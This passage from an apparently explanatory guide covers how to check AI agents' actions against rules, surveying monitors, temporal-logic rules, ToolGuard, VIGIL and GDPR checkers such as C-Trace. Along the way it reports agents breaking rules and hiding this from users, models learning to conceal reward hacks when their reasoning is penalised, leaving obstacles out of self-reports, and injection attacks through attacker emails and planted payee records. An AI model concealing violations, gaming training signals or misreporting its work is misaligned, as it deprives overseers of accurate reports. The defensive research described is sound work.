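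Reading an agent's reasoning can even make a checker miss more violations. In a UK AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of runs in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the increase, and the two models are closely related and may share blind spots. In other experiments, though, the reasoning helped a checker catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal.

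Given these mixed results, a cautious layer would reach a verdict from the recorded actions before reading the reasoning. It could use the reasoning to send a run to a person for review, but not to cancel a violation that the actions had already established. This takes some of the reviewers' time, but it prevents a persuasive explanation from overturning a correct verdict.

### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

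A developer with many violation reports may want to use them to train the agent, but Google's experience shows how this can go wrong. In October 2026 Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) and an accompanying post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google analysed a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacks (ways of getting a high score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

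Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. The frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61% during training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. A team that counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have thought the penalty was working.

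In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often. The model still mentioned almost two thirds of them at the end, so its reasoning remained useful, though less than before.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025, when penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intentions. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google now avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, but it uses what they find to strengthen its systems in other ways.

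A validation layer should therefore keep any flag based on reasoning out of the agent's training reward. The shop can still use such a flag to find and fix a confusing instruction or a faulty tool. If it trains the agent on violations at all, it should identify those violations from the recorded actions.

Even that may not be completely safe. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which researchers penalised a model for admitting in its final output that it had cheated. The model stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning too, although the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning. Because the researchers penalised an admission, the experiments don't show that penalising a forbidden tool call would have the same effect. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* notes that the wider evidence is inconsistent, with training making reasoning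 less useful in some experiments but not in others. A team that trains on violations could hold back some scenarios and compare, before and after training, how often the agent breaks a rule in them without mentioning it.

### When the agent considers a forbidden act and rejects it

Mowshowitz reports a test in which Gemini 4 Argon considered hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run. It reasoned that this would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI and concluded "I MUST NOT DO THAT". A filter that searched the reasoning for forbidden acts would flag this passage, even if the agent then left the compiler alone and broke no rule about its actions.

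The same applies in the shop. An agent that writes "I could refund this now, but I have to read the date first" and then reads the date has followed that part of R1. Reporting a violation here would be a false alarm, and training on that report would penalise the agent for thinking about the rule.

The passage may still deserve a note for the developer, because Gemini's stated reason for refusing was concern about how it would look in a research paper. An agent that complies for this reason might behave differently when it believes nobody is watching, so it would be sensible to rerun the scenario with fewer signs of a test.

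The opposite case is easier to judge. In *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a currency-conversion agent is told to do no arithmetic itself and to stop and tell the user if a tool seems faulty. According to the post, the agent received an unexpected tool response, recognised the relevant rule and the option of refusing, then broke the rule and concealed this from the user. The violation would be the same if the agent had written nothing. The reasoning is evidence that the agent knew about the rule, so making the instruction clearer may not be enough.

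### When the agent refuses politely after calling the tool

An agent's reply to the user can also conflict with its actions. AgentTrust, a tool described in *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) by the software company Red Hat, tests whether agents stay within the abilities they declare. Red Hat gives the example of a weather agent that receives a request unrelated to weather. The agent correctly replies that it can help only with weather, but it has already called a tool that it never declared.

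In each AgentTrust test, an LLM judge rates the reply from 0 to 1, and a separate check looks at the tool calls. The polite refusal earns a high rating, but the undeclared call reduces the test's score to zero. A single such call in any test also reduces the agent's overall trust score to zero. If the agent instead uses its declared weather tool for an unrelated request, it loses half the score for that test.

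If the shop's agent looks up another customer's address and then declines to reveal it, the verdict should be based on the tool call, because refusing can't undo the lookup. The lookup is a violation if the rule covers reading the data and not only disclosing it.

A zero score doesn't distinguish a harmless lookup from a payment, so the developer also needs to see the call itself. Red Hat doesn't score tool calls that return an error, reasoning that the errors reflect the reliability of the system behind the tool. This makes sense when a server is down, but an agent's attempt at a forbidden call is worth reporting even if the tool rejects it.

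Red Hat describes these patterns but gives no detection rates. AgentTrust so far covers only single exchanges, not long conversations. AgentTrust learns which tools are normal by watching the agent handle legitimate requests, so an agent with dozens of tools may have some that the tests never use. The shop could avoid this problem by listing the permitted tools by hand.

An agent's reports about its own work will probably still need checking. According to Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described what they had done. For the shop, R3 should therefore test both whether the agent sent the customer a message and whether that message matches the refund in the database.

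## Behavioural rules and what counts as breaking one

A program can check a rule only if the rule gives a definite answer for a given decision trace. R1 does this if the trace contains order dates, but a rule such as "Be careful with refunds" is too vague. Most company policies are between these two in precision, so somebody has to turn them into precise conditions, and the validation layer will report only what those conditions cover.

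### Four classes of rule

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues sort rules by the information a checker needs to apply them. The table gives an example of each class for the shop.

| Class | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | A refund may not exceed $100. | □ ∀o, a. refund(o, a) ⇒ a ≤ 100 |
| Relation to earlier data | The agent must read an order's date before refunding it. | □ ∀o. refund(o) ⇒ ◆ read_date(o) |
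| Time window | The agent must have read the date in the last ten minutes. | □ ∀o. refund(o) ⇒ ◆[0, 10 min] read_date(o) |
| Meaning of text | Messages may not blame the customer. | □ ∀m. message(m) ⇒ ¬ blames_customer(m) |

The symbol □ means "at every event in the run", ∀o means "for every order o", ⇒ means "requires", ¬ means "not" and ◆ means "at some point in the past".

A checker can apply the $100 limit by looking at one call. To apply the rule about reading dates, it needs a record of the run so far, and the ten-minute version also needs a clock. The clock mattered when Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues gave the ordering rules for their evacuation agent to DejaVu, an existing monitor whose basic version can't handle time limits. DejaVu found five of the six violations that their own monitor had reported. It missed the sixth, in which the agent had every clearance it needed but launched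 an urgent evacuation too late. MonPoly, which does handle time limits, found all six.

For rules about meaning, a formula is not enough. Something, usually an LLM judge, still has to read the message and decide whether it blames the customer. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues found that about 29% of the attacks in STAC fall under rules of this kind. On R-Judge, where the harm often lies in bad advice or a leaked secret, their general rules about approval before risky actions flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records, along with 16.3% of the safe ones.

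Many rules belong to more than one class. For R3, a program can check that a message exists at the right point, so the judge has to read only that message.

### Writing R1 with "once in the past"

The formula ◆φ is true at an event if φ is true at that event or was true at any earlier one. A monitor doesn't need to reread the trace to work this out, because each answer follows from the one before:

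◆φ is true at event i if φ is true at event i, or if ◆φ was true at event i − 1.

For R1, the monitor's list of orders must also include their dates, because the full rule has an age limit:

□ ∀o. refund(o) ⇒ ∃d. (◆ date(o, d)) ∧ (now − d < 30 days)

In words, whenever the agent refunds an order o, a tool result must already have given a date d for that order, and d must be less than 30 days before the refund.

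At e4, the only date in the trace is the customer's date of birth, so no value of d satisfies the condition and the agent has broken R1. This result depends on typing events correctly, because a monitor that accepted any date would have accepted the date of birth.

The variable o appears on both sides of the arrow, so the date must belong to the order that the agent refunds. If the two sides used different variables, an agent could read the date of one order and refund another. One of the attacks that Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues designed exploits this kind of gap by using an agent that holds a valid permission for the wrong thing.

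These formulas come from metric first-order temporal logic. "Temporal" refers to the order of events, "first-order" to variables such as o, and "metric" to time limits. Ordinary code could keep the same list of dates, as Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues acknowledge. But a formula lets people read the rule separately from the program that checks it, and change the program without rewriting the rule. When the team ran the same rules on the STAC attacks with MonPoly and three other checkers, all four flagged the same 347 attacks.

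### From policy text to code: ToolGuard

Few companies write their policies in temporal logic. ToolGuard, from IBM Research, starts with an ordinary policy document and produces Python functions, called guards, that check a tool call before the agent makes it. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) tested it on the airline tasks of τ-bench. The airline's policy lets customers cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. After that, economy passengers can cancel only if they have travel insurance or the airline cancelled the flight. The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation before cancelling.

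ToolGuard turns this passage into a guard in five steps:

1. A language model reads the policy and the descriptions of the tools, and lists the passages that apply to each tool. The whole passage above belongs to the tool cancel_reservation. The model splits it into separate rules and records the source sentence for each. If a program couldn't check a rule before the call with the information available, the model archives the rule with an explanation for a human expert.
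2. The model writes examples of requests that comply with each rule and requests that violate it. Cancelling an economy reservation 18 hours after booking complies. Cancelling one after 36 hours without insurance is a violation.
3. The model turns each example into a software test with invented tool results. In one test, three passengers want to fly but the simulated lookup reports only two free seats, so the guard must object.
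4. The model writes the guard, runs the tests and revises the code until every test passes or it reaches a limit on attempts.
5. When the agent is about to call cancel_reservation, ToolGuard runs every guard for that tool. If one of them finds a violation, the agent receives an explanation and has to reconsider.

For the shop, the guard for R1 might look like this:

```python
def guard_issue_refund(order_id):
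    order = get_order(order_id)        # read-only lookup
    if now() - order.date >= timedelta(days=30):
        raise PolicyViolation("Order is 30 or more days old")
```

One test would use an order from 12 days ago, which should pass, and another would use an order from 45 days ago, which should be flagged as a violation.

This guard looks up the date itself, so it stops a refund for an old order even if the agent never checked the date. But it doesn't test whether the agent read the date. If order 1182 is 12 days old, the guard lets e4 through, although the agent broke half of R1 by not reading the date.

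Zwerdling and colleagues measured the accuracy of each step separately. GPT-4o was one of the two best models at matching passages to tools. It found 77% of the relevant passages, and 88% of the passages it chose were correct. The missed passages are the bigger problem, because a reviewer can easily delete a wrong rule but has to search the policy to find a missing one. Accuracy fell when the researchers added unrelated policies to the document. GPT-4.1 wrote the best guards, which passed an average of 82% of 61 handwritten tests when it worked from a human's list of rules and 75% when it worked from GPT-4o's list.

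Even these imperfect guards raised the agent's success rate from 45.0% to 68.5% on 22 tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. The number of tasks the agent got right in all ten attempts rose from 5 to 11. All the models are now old, and current ones would probably write better code.

Researchers disagree about whether ToolGuard's guards have access to the conversation. Zwerdling and colleagues list it among the inputs, and *PolicyGuide* (2026) also says that ToolGuard can use it. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), however, the generated guards have no access to the conversation, so they could not check whether a customer confirmed a cancellation. The package's public documentation, PyPI's *Policy adherence code generation for guarding AI agent tools*, seems to support the second view. In its examples, a guard receives the tool's name, its arguments and a way to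 call other tools, but no messages. A team with rules about confirmation should test whether guards can read the conversation before relying on the package.

A guard attached to a tool also does nothing if the agent never calls the tool. If the shop's agent didn't tell the customer about the refund, the guard would have no call to check. Zwerdling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and it matters more for capable models. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in 580 scenarios and found that missing tool calls accounted for 52–57% of the stronger models' failures. Rules like R3 therefore need a check at the end of the run.

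Other researchers want stronger assurance than tests can give. *NOMOS* (2026) points out that tests support a guard only for the cases they cover, and proposes checks whose properties a program verifies in advance. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write the policy in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and check every call against it. Verification can show that a check implements the formal policy correctly, but people still have to decide whether the formal policy means the same as the original text.

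### Rules about whole runs: VIGIL

VIGIL takes a different approach, with a small language for describing the order of events. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, designed it for skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that an agent can load. The language has six basic forms:

| Form | Requirement | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | A never happens. | The agent never deletes a customer's account. |
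| Precedence | B happens before A. | The agent reads the date before a refund. |
| Response | B happens after A. | The agent tells the customer after a refund. |
| Bounded response | B happens within a set number of events after A. | The agent tells the customer within five events. |
| Resolution | B settles the last A before the run ends. | The agent confirms the final version of an edited order. |
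| Until | After A, C may not happen until B does. | After a customer reports a stolen card, the agent makes no refund until it has verified their identity. |

A and B can share a variable, just as both sides of the R1 formula share o. The part of R1 about reading the date becomes a precedence rule in which the refund and the lookup must be for the same order.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6 in the experiments, translates the skill's instructions into these forms. VIGIL then checks the run with a solver rather than the language model. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. VIGIL gives it the facts of the run and one rule at a time. If the facts contradict the rule, the agent has broken it, and the solver identifies the event whose condition failed, which would be e4 for R1.

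VIGIL can express orderings that a ToolGuard guard can't. Its patterns can compare a value with a list, a piece of text or another value, but they can't do arithmetic, so checking the 30-day limit would require something extra, such as a field in the trace that gives the order's age group. The bound in "bounded response" is a number of events, not minutes, so a developer who needs time windows would do better with a monitor such as MonPoly.

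The translation step can also miss skipped checks. The model may use only actions and values that appear in the run, and must mark any rule it can't express with them as unsupported. In the shop's run the agent never looks up an order, so the model can't use the action that R1 requires. The formal definition treats a missing action as one that never happened, which gives the correct verdict, but the model might mark R1 as unsupported before it reaches the solver. The shop could avoid this by compiling its rules once, from the full list of tools.

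### Where ambiguity enters

A precise translation of a rule can still be wrong. One skill that Li, Chen and colleagues tested had a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. The language model left out the word "bulk" when translating it, so VIGIL raised a false alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. Restoring the word would fix that case, but somebody would still have to decide how many changes count as bulk.

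R1 has similar gaps. The 30 days could start when the customer pays or when the parcel arrives. "Reading the order's date" might or might not include reading a message where the customer states it. A language model that writes a guard has to choose an interpretation, and its choice may be hard to notice in code that runs without errors.

Instructions can also contradict each other. Li, Chen and colleagues found an example command in a set of skills from Cloudflare that broke the set's own rule on handling secrets, so an agent that copied the example would violate the rule.

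The best protection is to have the person responsible for the policy review the rules before anyone generates code. ToolGuard separates the two stages for this reason, according to PyPI, and can check whether each rule is unambiguous and enforceable. The generated examples are especially useful in this review because a manager who can't read Python can still say whether a refund on day 30 should go through.

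Ambiguity also affects how to read published accuracy figures. When Li, Chen and colleagues labelled runs for their main test of VIGIL, they left out those with an ambiguous specification or too little evidence in the trace. Their results therefore describe how well VIGIL works when people can tell what the rule requires, which may not be the case with a company's first draft of its policies.

### What memory of earlier events buys

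Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues used simulation to compare a checker limited to one call at a time with their full system, which combines memory, locations and the meaning of text. They designed nine attacks on the evacuation agent and nine legitimate runs.

| Checker | Attacks missed | Legitimate runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 67% | 33% |
| Full combination, default setting | 11% | 0% |
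| Full combination, strict setting | 0% | 0% |

The single-call checker had information on which records contained casualty data, but not on whether anyone had authorised their release or whether another copy existed, so it refused every attempt to release or delete such a record, including legitimate ones. It also didn't check whether the destination was permitted, so a lack of memory doesn't explain all of its errors. The full system's default and strict settings differ on one attack, where the evidence came from a simple keyword search. The default setting referred the case to a person, which the table counts as a miss, and the strict setting refused the call.

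With only nine attacks, a perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 29.9%. The researchers then generated 400 random variations of their scenarios, and the full system again made no errors, which lowers the upper limit to 1.8%. But the team had designed the underlying attacks with its own rules in mind, and had also built the single-call checker, modelled on a published system. The comparison shows why such rules require memory, but it is a weaker guide to how the system would do against unfamiliar attacks.

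The recorded runs that Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues replayed offer evidence from attacks that other people designed. They describe two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In one, the agent pays a supplier who appears in the transaction history. In the other, it pays an account number that appears only in an attacker's email. The difference lies in the earlier results, so the team's rule flags a transfer only if the payee is new:

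transfer(p) ∧ ¬ ◆ known_payee(p)

Here ∧ means "and", and the formula describes the violation, not the requirement. This is the payee check from the comparison of trace fields. It cut the share of harmless banking runs flagged to 24.0% and the detection rate to 70.0%. A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients reduced flags on harmless runs from 15.2% to 10.9%, and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. All of these runs come from GPT-4o, an old model, and newer agents may make different mistakes. Memory made the rules more selective, but the payee check still flags nearly a quarter of harmless banking runs, so a person needs to sort through its reports.

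An attacker can also falsify the memory that a rule relies on. The researchers added one line to the recorded data that presented the attacker's account as an earlier payee. The rule then accepted the attacker in 94% of the 403 banking runs that it had previously flagged. The planted line stopped working once the researchers changed the rule to accept a payee only if the name came from the result of a lookup that the agent had requested. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get around the check.

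VIGIL's results suggest when it helps for a monitor to keep track of earlier calls. The main test had 72 runs with a violation and 80 without. VIGIL caught 95.8% of the violations and raised 8 false alarms. AgentSpec and Progent, two systems that check each call separately, caught 47.2% and 55.6%, with 12 and 47 false alarms. Li, Chen and colleagues had to approximate some of the rules to fit these two systems, which may have put the systems at a disadvantage. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, AgentSpec caught 96.7% and VIGIL 99.3%. A developer whose rules can all be checked from a single call, like the $100 limit, would therefore gain little from a more complicated monitor.

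### What a violation is

In the simplest definition, a run violates a rule if the rule's condition is false for the run's decision trace. Whether a violation occurred therefore depends only on the rule and the trace, not on what the agent intended or whether anyone was harmed. Several common situations test this definition.

A bad outcome is a violation only if the agent broke a rule. Suppose the agent follows all three of the shop's rules but refunds a customer who never returned the goods. The shop loses money, but no rule mentions returns, so this is not a violation. The developer should still hear about the gap in the rules. Li, Chen and colleagues found a real case in which an agent using an NVIDIA skill kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors because the instructions set no limit on retries. They classed this as a violation caused by a gap in the specification, and NVIDIA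 acknowledged that the cost was a real concern. Under the definition used here, it is a violation only if the validation layer has its own rule on retries. The distinction affects the repair because the developer has to add a limit before anyone can expect the agent to respect it.

If the layer blocks a forbidden refund, no money moves, but the agent still attempted it. Whether the attempt breaks the rule depends on whether "refund" in the formula means a requested refund or a completed one. VIGIL's language lets rule authors specify which, because each event records whether the call succeeded.

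When testing an agent, counting attempted violations is more informative than counting only completed ones. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues ran 400 simulated missions with a simple planning program that didn't know the rules. Without a layer to refuse forbidden calls, the planner reached a forbidden state in 77.0% of missions. With the layer, it never did, but the layer refused at least one call in 308 missions, also 77%. A report that counted only completed violations would show none for the planner with the layer in place. Similarly, on τ²-bench, Sankar and colleagues' unguarded agents made at least 33 forbidden calls, while their guarded agents made none. These numbers include only calls that went through, so they measure the guard rather than the agent's own compliance.

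**A chain of allowed steps.** In the evacuation scenario, the agent requests a protective medical marking for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then amends the cargo list, where the cargo field still looks harmless but the accompanying text mentions ammunition. Finally, the aircraft crosses the line. Each step is allowed by itself, but a medical aircraft may not carry ammunition under a protective marking. The definition covers this case because it applies to the whole trace. The crossing makes the condition false, but the witness should also include the marking and the amended cargo list, because the crossing alone would look to a developer like an ordinary flight.

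### Skipped checks with lucky outcomes

The remaining hard case is the near-miss, where the agent skips a required check and the result happens to comply. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline customer who asks to cancel a reservation and says they booked it this morning. Some agents cancel without looking up the booking time. If the customer is telling the truth, the final database is correct and an ordinary test records a success, even though the agent would also have cancelled for a customer who lied.

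The researchers, who also work at IBM, define a near-miss in terms of the information the agent had. A call that changes a record is adequately informed if, for every lookup that the call's guards need, the agent has already made that lookup or another that returns the same information. Otherwise the call is a near-miss, as long as the outcome was correct. Their method for finding one in a finished run follows from this:

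1. Find each call that changed a record.
2. Run the ToolGuard guard for that call with the same arguments.
3. Whenever the guard needs to look something up, search the earlier tool results for the same information.
4. If the information isn't there, report that the agent acted without it.

At e4, the guard for R1 depends on the date of order 1182. The search of earlier results doesn't find it, so the method reports that the agent acted without it. If the order was 12 days old, e4 is a near-miss, but if it was 45 days old, the refund itself was also forbidden. The method would report the same thing even if the customer had mentioned the date in e1, because it accepts only tool results as evidence.

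R1 explicitly requires the agent to read the date, so e4 violates it in either case. Many policies state only the limit. Under a rule that forbids refunds after 30 days, a refund on day 12 complies even if the agent never read the date, and the near-miss would go unreported unless the layer checked for it separately. The shop's report could record both that the agent skipped the check and whether the order was within the limit.

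Rabinovich and colleagues tested six models on a corrected version of the τ²-bench airline tasks, with 200 runs per model. Near-misses occurred in 8–17% of the runs in which the agent made a call that could change a record (85 to 144 runs per model), and in 4.0–8.5% of all runs. GPT-5-chat had the highest rate and Qwen2.5-72b the lowest, but Qwen often changed records unnecessarily, which enlarged its denominator. Only about 8 to 17 runs per model had near-misses, too few for a reliable ranking. Agents most often failed to check whether a new flight was available before moving a passenger onto it.

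The accuracy of the search depended heavily on which model wrote the search program. Claude Sonnet 4's program agreed with every label in a set of about 400 runs that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. GPT-5.1-Codex's program also found every near-miss, but most of its reports were false alarms because it did not account for information that the agent had already obtained by another route. The team used these runs to choose Claude's program for the main results, so its perfect score may somewhat overstate its accuracy. The method also depends on the guards being correct, because if ToolGuard overlooks a rule, the search will not look for the missing check.

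A developer can confirm a near-miss in the simulator by changing the age of order 1182 to 45 days, leaving everything else the same and running the scenario again. The agent in the example never looked at the date, so it would see nothing different before e4 and would probably issue the refund again. This time the final database would also show the violation.

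## Rules about the use of data

The shop's agent can use the same email tool lawfully or unlawfully. It may email a customer to confirm a refund, but it needs their consent to send an advertisement. It may send a message about an order to the person who placed it but not to their neighbour. A request to delete someone's data can make previously allowed messages unlawful. A rule that covers only the tool and its arguments can't distinguish these cases, so data-use rules also depend on consent, purpose, recipient and earlier requests.

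Many rules about the use of data come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) presents C-Trace, a monitor that checks four of the law's principles: consent, purpose limitation (using data only for declared purposes), data minimisation (using only the data a purpose needs) and the right to erasure.

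### Four principles as formulas

C-Trace adds two labels to each event e: the categories of personal data it carries, written C(e), and the purposes it serves, written Π(e). A recogniser finds the categories in messages and tool arguments. The purposes come from a policy that assigns each tool to a purpose, plus any purpose that the user's request names. The shop's policy might look like this:

| Purpose | Data it needs | Consent required |
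|---|---|---|
| Support | name, email address, order number | no |
| Marketing | email address | yes |

Support needs no consent here because the shop treats it as a "legitimate interest", a separate legal ground for using personal data. C-Trace's consent rule makes an exception for such purposes, which it collects in the set LegInt:

∀i, c ∈ C(eᵢ), π ∈ Π(eᵢ): processes(eᵢ, c) ∧ π ∉ LegInt ⇒ ∃j < i: eⱼ = Consent(·, π, ⊤)

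In words, if an event processes personal data for any other purpose, an earlier event must record consent for that purpose. The dot stands for any value, and ⊤ means that the answer was yes. Event e6 breaks the rule because the agent uses an email address for marketing and no earlier event records consent. A customer who writes "I agreed to marketing yesterday" doesn't change the verdict, because C-Trace accepts consent only from the application's records. The shop should therefore copy existing consents into the start of the trace, or the monitor would flag marketing emails to customers who consented last year.

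The formula has two gaps. Because of the dot, one customer's consent would cover another customer in the same run. Consent also still counts after the customer withdraws it. The shop could close both gaps by requiring that the customer's own latest decision about marketing was to consent.

The purpose labels need care too. If the shop's policy labeled send_email as support because the tool also sends receipts, e6 would count as support and need no consent. The retail service that Kahani and colleagues tested avoids this problem by having a separate tool for marketing emails.

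Purpose limitation has the shortest formula, where D is the set of purposes the shop has declared:

∀i, π ∈ Π(eᵢ): π ∈ D

A rule may limit an agent to using data for the purposes a company has declared. If a shop declared only support and marketing, an agent that copied customers' addresses to an analytics service would break this rule. The rule is weak if the declared purposes are vague. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that companies tend to choose broad purposes, such as "improving services", and suggests limiting an agent to the data needed for the task its user authorised.

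Data minimisation applies to tool calls:

∀i: eᵢ = ToolCall(·) ⇒ C(eᵢ) ⊆ ⋃{necessary(π) : π ∈ Π(eᵢ)}

Every category of data in the call must be necessary for at least one of the call's purposes. The lookup at e2 passes because it contains only an email address. A lookup that also included the customer's date of birth would fail.

The last formula covers erasure, where s is an identifier for the person who asked for it:

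∀i, j: eᵢ = Erasure(·, s) ∧ j > i ⇒ ¬discloses(eⱼ, s)

Suppose the customer asks for erasure straight after e5. The marketing email at e6 then breaks this rule as well as the consent rule. But if the agent confirms the refund by email, as R3 might require, that message contains the customer's email address and breaks the rule too. Developers can add exceptions, for example for legal obligations, and the shop would need one here. The rule can also be too lenient, because it checks only for the person's identifier. A message that gave only the erased customer's street address would pass.

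### When a tool returns too much

At e3 the lookup tool returns the customer's name, email, address and date of birth, but the refund doesn't require the address or date of birth. C-Trace reports no violation because its minimisation rule covers tool calls, and e3 is a tool result. The rule targets agents that put unnecessary data into a request, and this agent sent only an email address.

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, also wouldn't count e3 by itself as a violation. They define over-exposure at the point where the agent sends data to an outside party:

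over-exposed = (sent − (necessary ∪ intended)) ∩ retrieved

An agent over-exposes data when it retrieves and passes on information that the task doesn't need and the user didn't ask to share. For example, a user wants to email a payment date to an auditor. The file tool returns the whole transaction record, and the agent forwards all of it, including the card number and security code. Researchers built a test environment from 6,675 real tools and found over-exposure in 57% of the possible chains of tool calls. A panel of language models judged 65% of the data fields that agents sent to be unnecessary.

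These figures are a reason to record e3 even if nothing has leaked yet. The date of birth is now in the agent's context and can end up in a later message. If another company hosts the language model, the data has already left the shop. *AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) accounts for this by treating the model's provider as an outside party that may be curious about the data it receives. Its monitor also tracks what tools send back to the agent, as well as recipients and how long the agent keeps data, which C-Trace's four formulas don't cover.

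The shop could extend the minimisation formula to tool results. The formula would then flag e3 and name the address and date of birth as the unnecessary categories. This flag should go to whoever maintains find_customer, since the agent had no narrower lookup to choose. If a narrower lookup were available and the agent still requested the full record, the agent would be at fault.

One fix is to remove the extra fields before the agent receives them. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes a hotel system that does this in the one function that all tool results pass through, so it also applies to any new tool. The system masks contact details and dates of birth but leaves guests' names, because a manager who asks who is arriving today needs them. The masking depends on column names, so it also hides a switchboard number if the column is called "phone".

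### How many violations C-Trace caught

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four simulated services: an online shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank that checks new customers' identities. Each used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an old model. They set up the agents not to refuse requests and gave the agents' tools fields for sensitive data, so that the results would measure the monitor and not the model's caution.

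Each service was tested with 400 attack dialogues, 100 for each principle, and 100 harmless ones. In the attacks, the simulated user falsely claimed to have consented, asked for data to be used for an undeclared purpose, supplied unnecessary personal details, or asked about a person after an erasure request. A program produced the requests for half of the attacks by rewording a few seed requests. The other half opened with a published jailbreak prompt (text written to make a model ignore its rules), followed by a request that named the tool. In half of the harmless dialogues, the user volunteered sensitive information.

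The researchers compared C-Trace with four baselines: no monitor, random blocking, a keyword filter that blocks fixed categories such as health and date of birth, and Presidio, Microsoft's tool for recognising personal data. They used random blocking only to compare false alarms. The table shows how often each kind of attack on the shop succeeded.

| Attack | No monitor | Keyword filter | Presidio | C-Trace |
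|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of consent | 100% | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Undeclared purpose | 59% | 58% | 49% | 0% |
| Unnecessary data | 90% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Recall after erasure | 50% | 47% | 50% | 0% |

The two filters work fairly well against unnecessary data, because a date of birth is never needed for a refund, whatever happened earlier. They barely help with consent or erasure, because a marketing email contains the same address as a receipt, and neither filter records what the customer agreed to or asked the shop to delete.

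The keyword filter also flagged 98% of the bank's ordinary dialogues, because an identity check legitimately needs a date of birth and a government ID. Presidio flagged at most 2% of the harmless dialogues at any service. Random blocking interrupted 72–88% of them, and C-Trace flagged none.

C-Trace stopped every violation at all four services, but this result assumes that it recognised every data category correctly. A separate program decided whether each attack had succeeded, but it read the same kind of trace and the same policy as the monitor. The result therefore shows that the formulas do what their designers intended, but not that they represent the law correctly. To check the legal side, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge 251 of the violations. Its judgements matched the program's in 88% of these cases, but in only 71% of those about consent, where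 it is often debatable whether a use of data requires consent.

Turning off one rule at a time showed how much each contributes. Without the consent rule, every false claim of consent succeeded at the shop and the bank. Without the minimisation rule, 41–90% of the attacks involving unnecessary data succeeded, depending on the service. Without the purpose limitation rule, at most 19% of the attacks that rule targets succeeded, because the consent rule usually flagged the same event.

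The researchers then tested C-Trace with a deliberately unreliable recogniser. When the recogniser missed each data category with a probability of 10%, C-Trace missed up to 12% of the violations, depending on the service and the attack. In a separate test, the recogniser added wrong categories at a rate of 10%, which caused false alarms in up to 16% of harmless dialogues. At error rates of 50%, these maximums rose to 60% and 54%.

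The formula explains why consent is so sensitive to recognition errors. If the recogniser misses the email address in e6, C(e6) is empty and the consent rule has no data to apply to. The shop's own rule, R2, avoids this weakness by referring to marketing emails directly. Purpose limitation was unaffected in these tests, but the researchers left the purpose labels intact, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the send_email tool were mislabelled.

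### Recognising personal data

An error rate of 10% may be optimistic. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested recognisers on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. For the most sensitive categories, such as health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, Presidio found 7% of the items, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. The best of these missed 23%, close to the 25% error rate in the C-Trace experiment, at which the monitor let through up to 33% of violations.

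REDACT contains many languages and partly hidden details, so it is probably harder than an English-speaking shop's messages. Presidio's results vary widely with the text. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), it found 75–78% of the personal details in tutoring conversations, but only 23–25% of the passages it marked were correct. It marked mathematical notation as identifiers. Order numbers and prices could cause similar false alarms in the shop's messages.

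Personal data is easier to recognize in a simulator because the developer invents the customers. The validation layer can have a list of every personal value in the database and search the trace for each one. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, use a strict version of this idea for agents with access to a computer's files. They place unique strings, known as canaries, in files of passwords and settings, then search for them in the agent's replies, the files it writes and the log of its tool calls. Searching the replies alone is not enough, because an agent can keep a password out of its reply and still copy it into a file.

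Exact text matching won't find a date of birth that the agent rewrites as "she turns forty in May". *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) therefore combines text matching with an LLM judge that looks for paraphrases. The two methods agreed 97.7% of the time on whether an agent had leaked something, so in the paper's scenarios text matching found most of what the judge found.

### Summaries and memories

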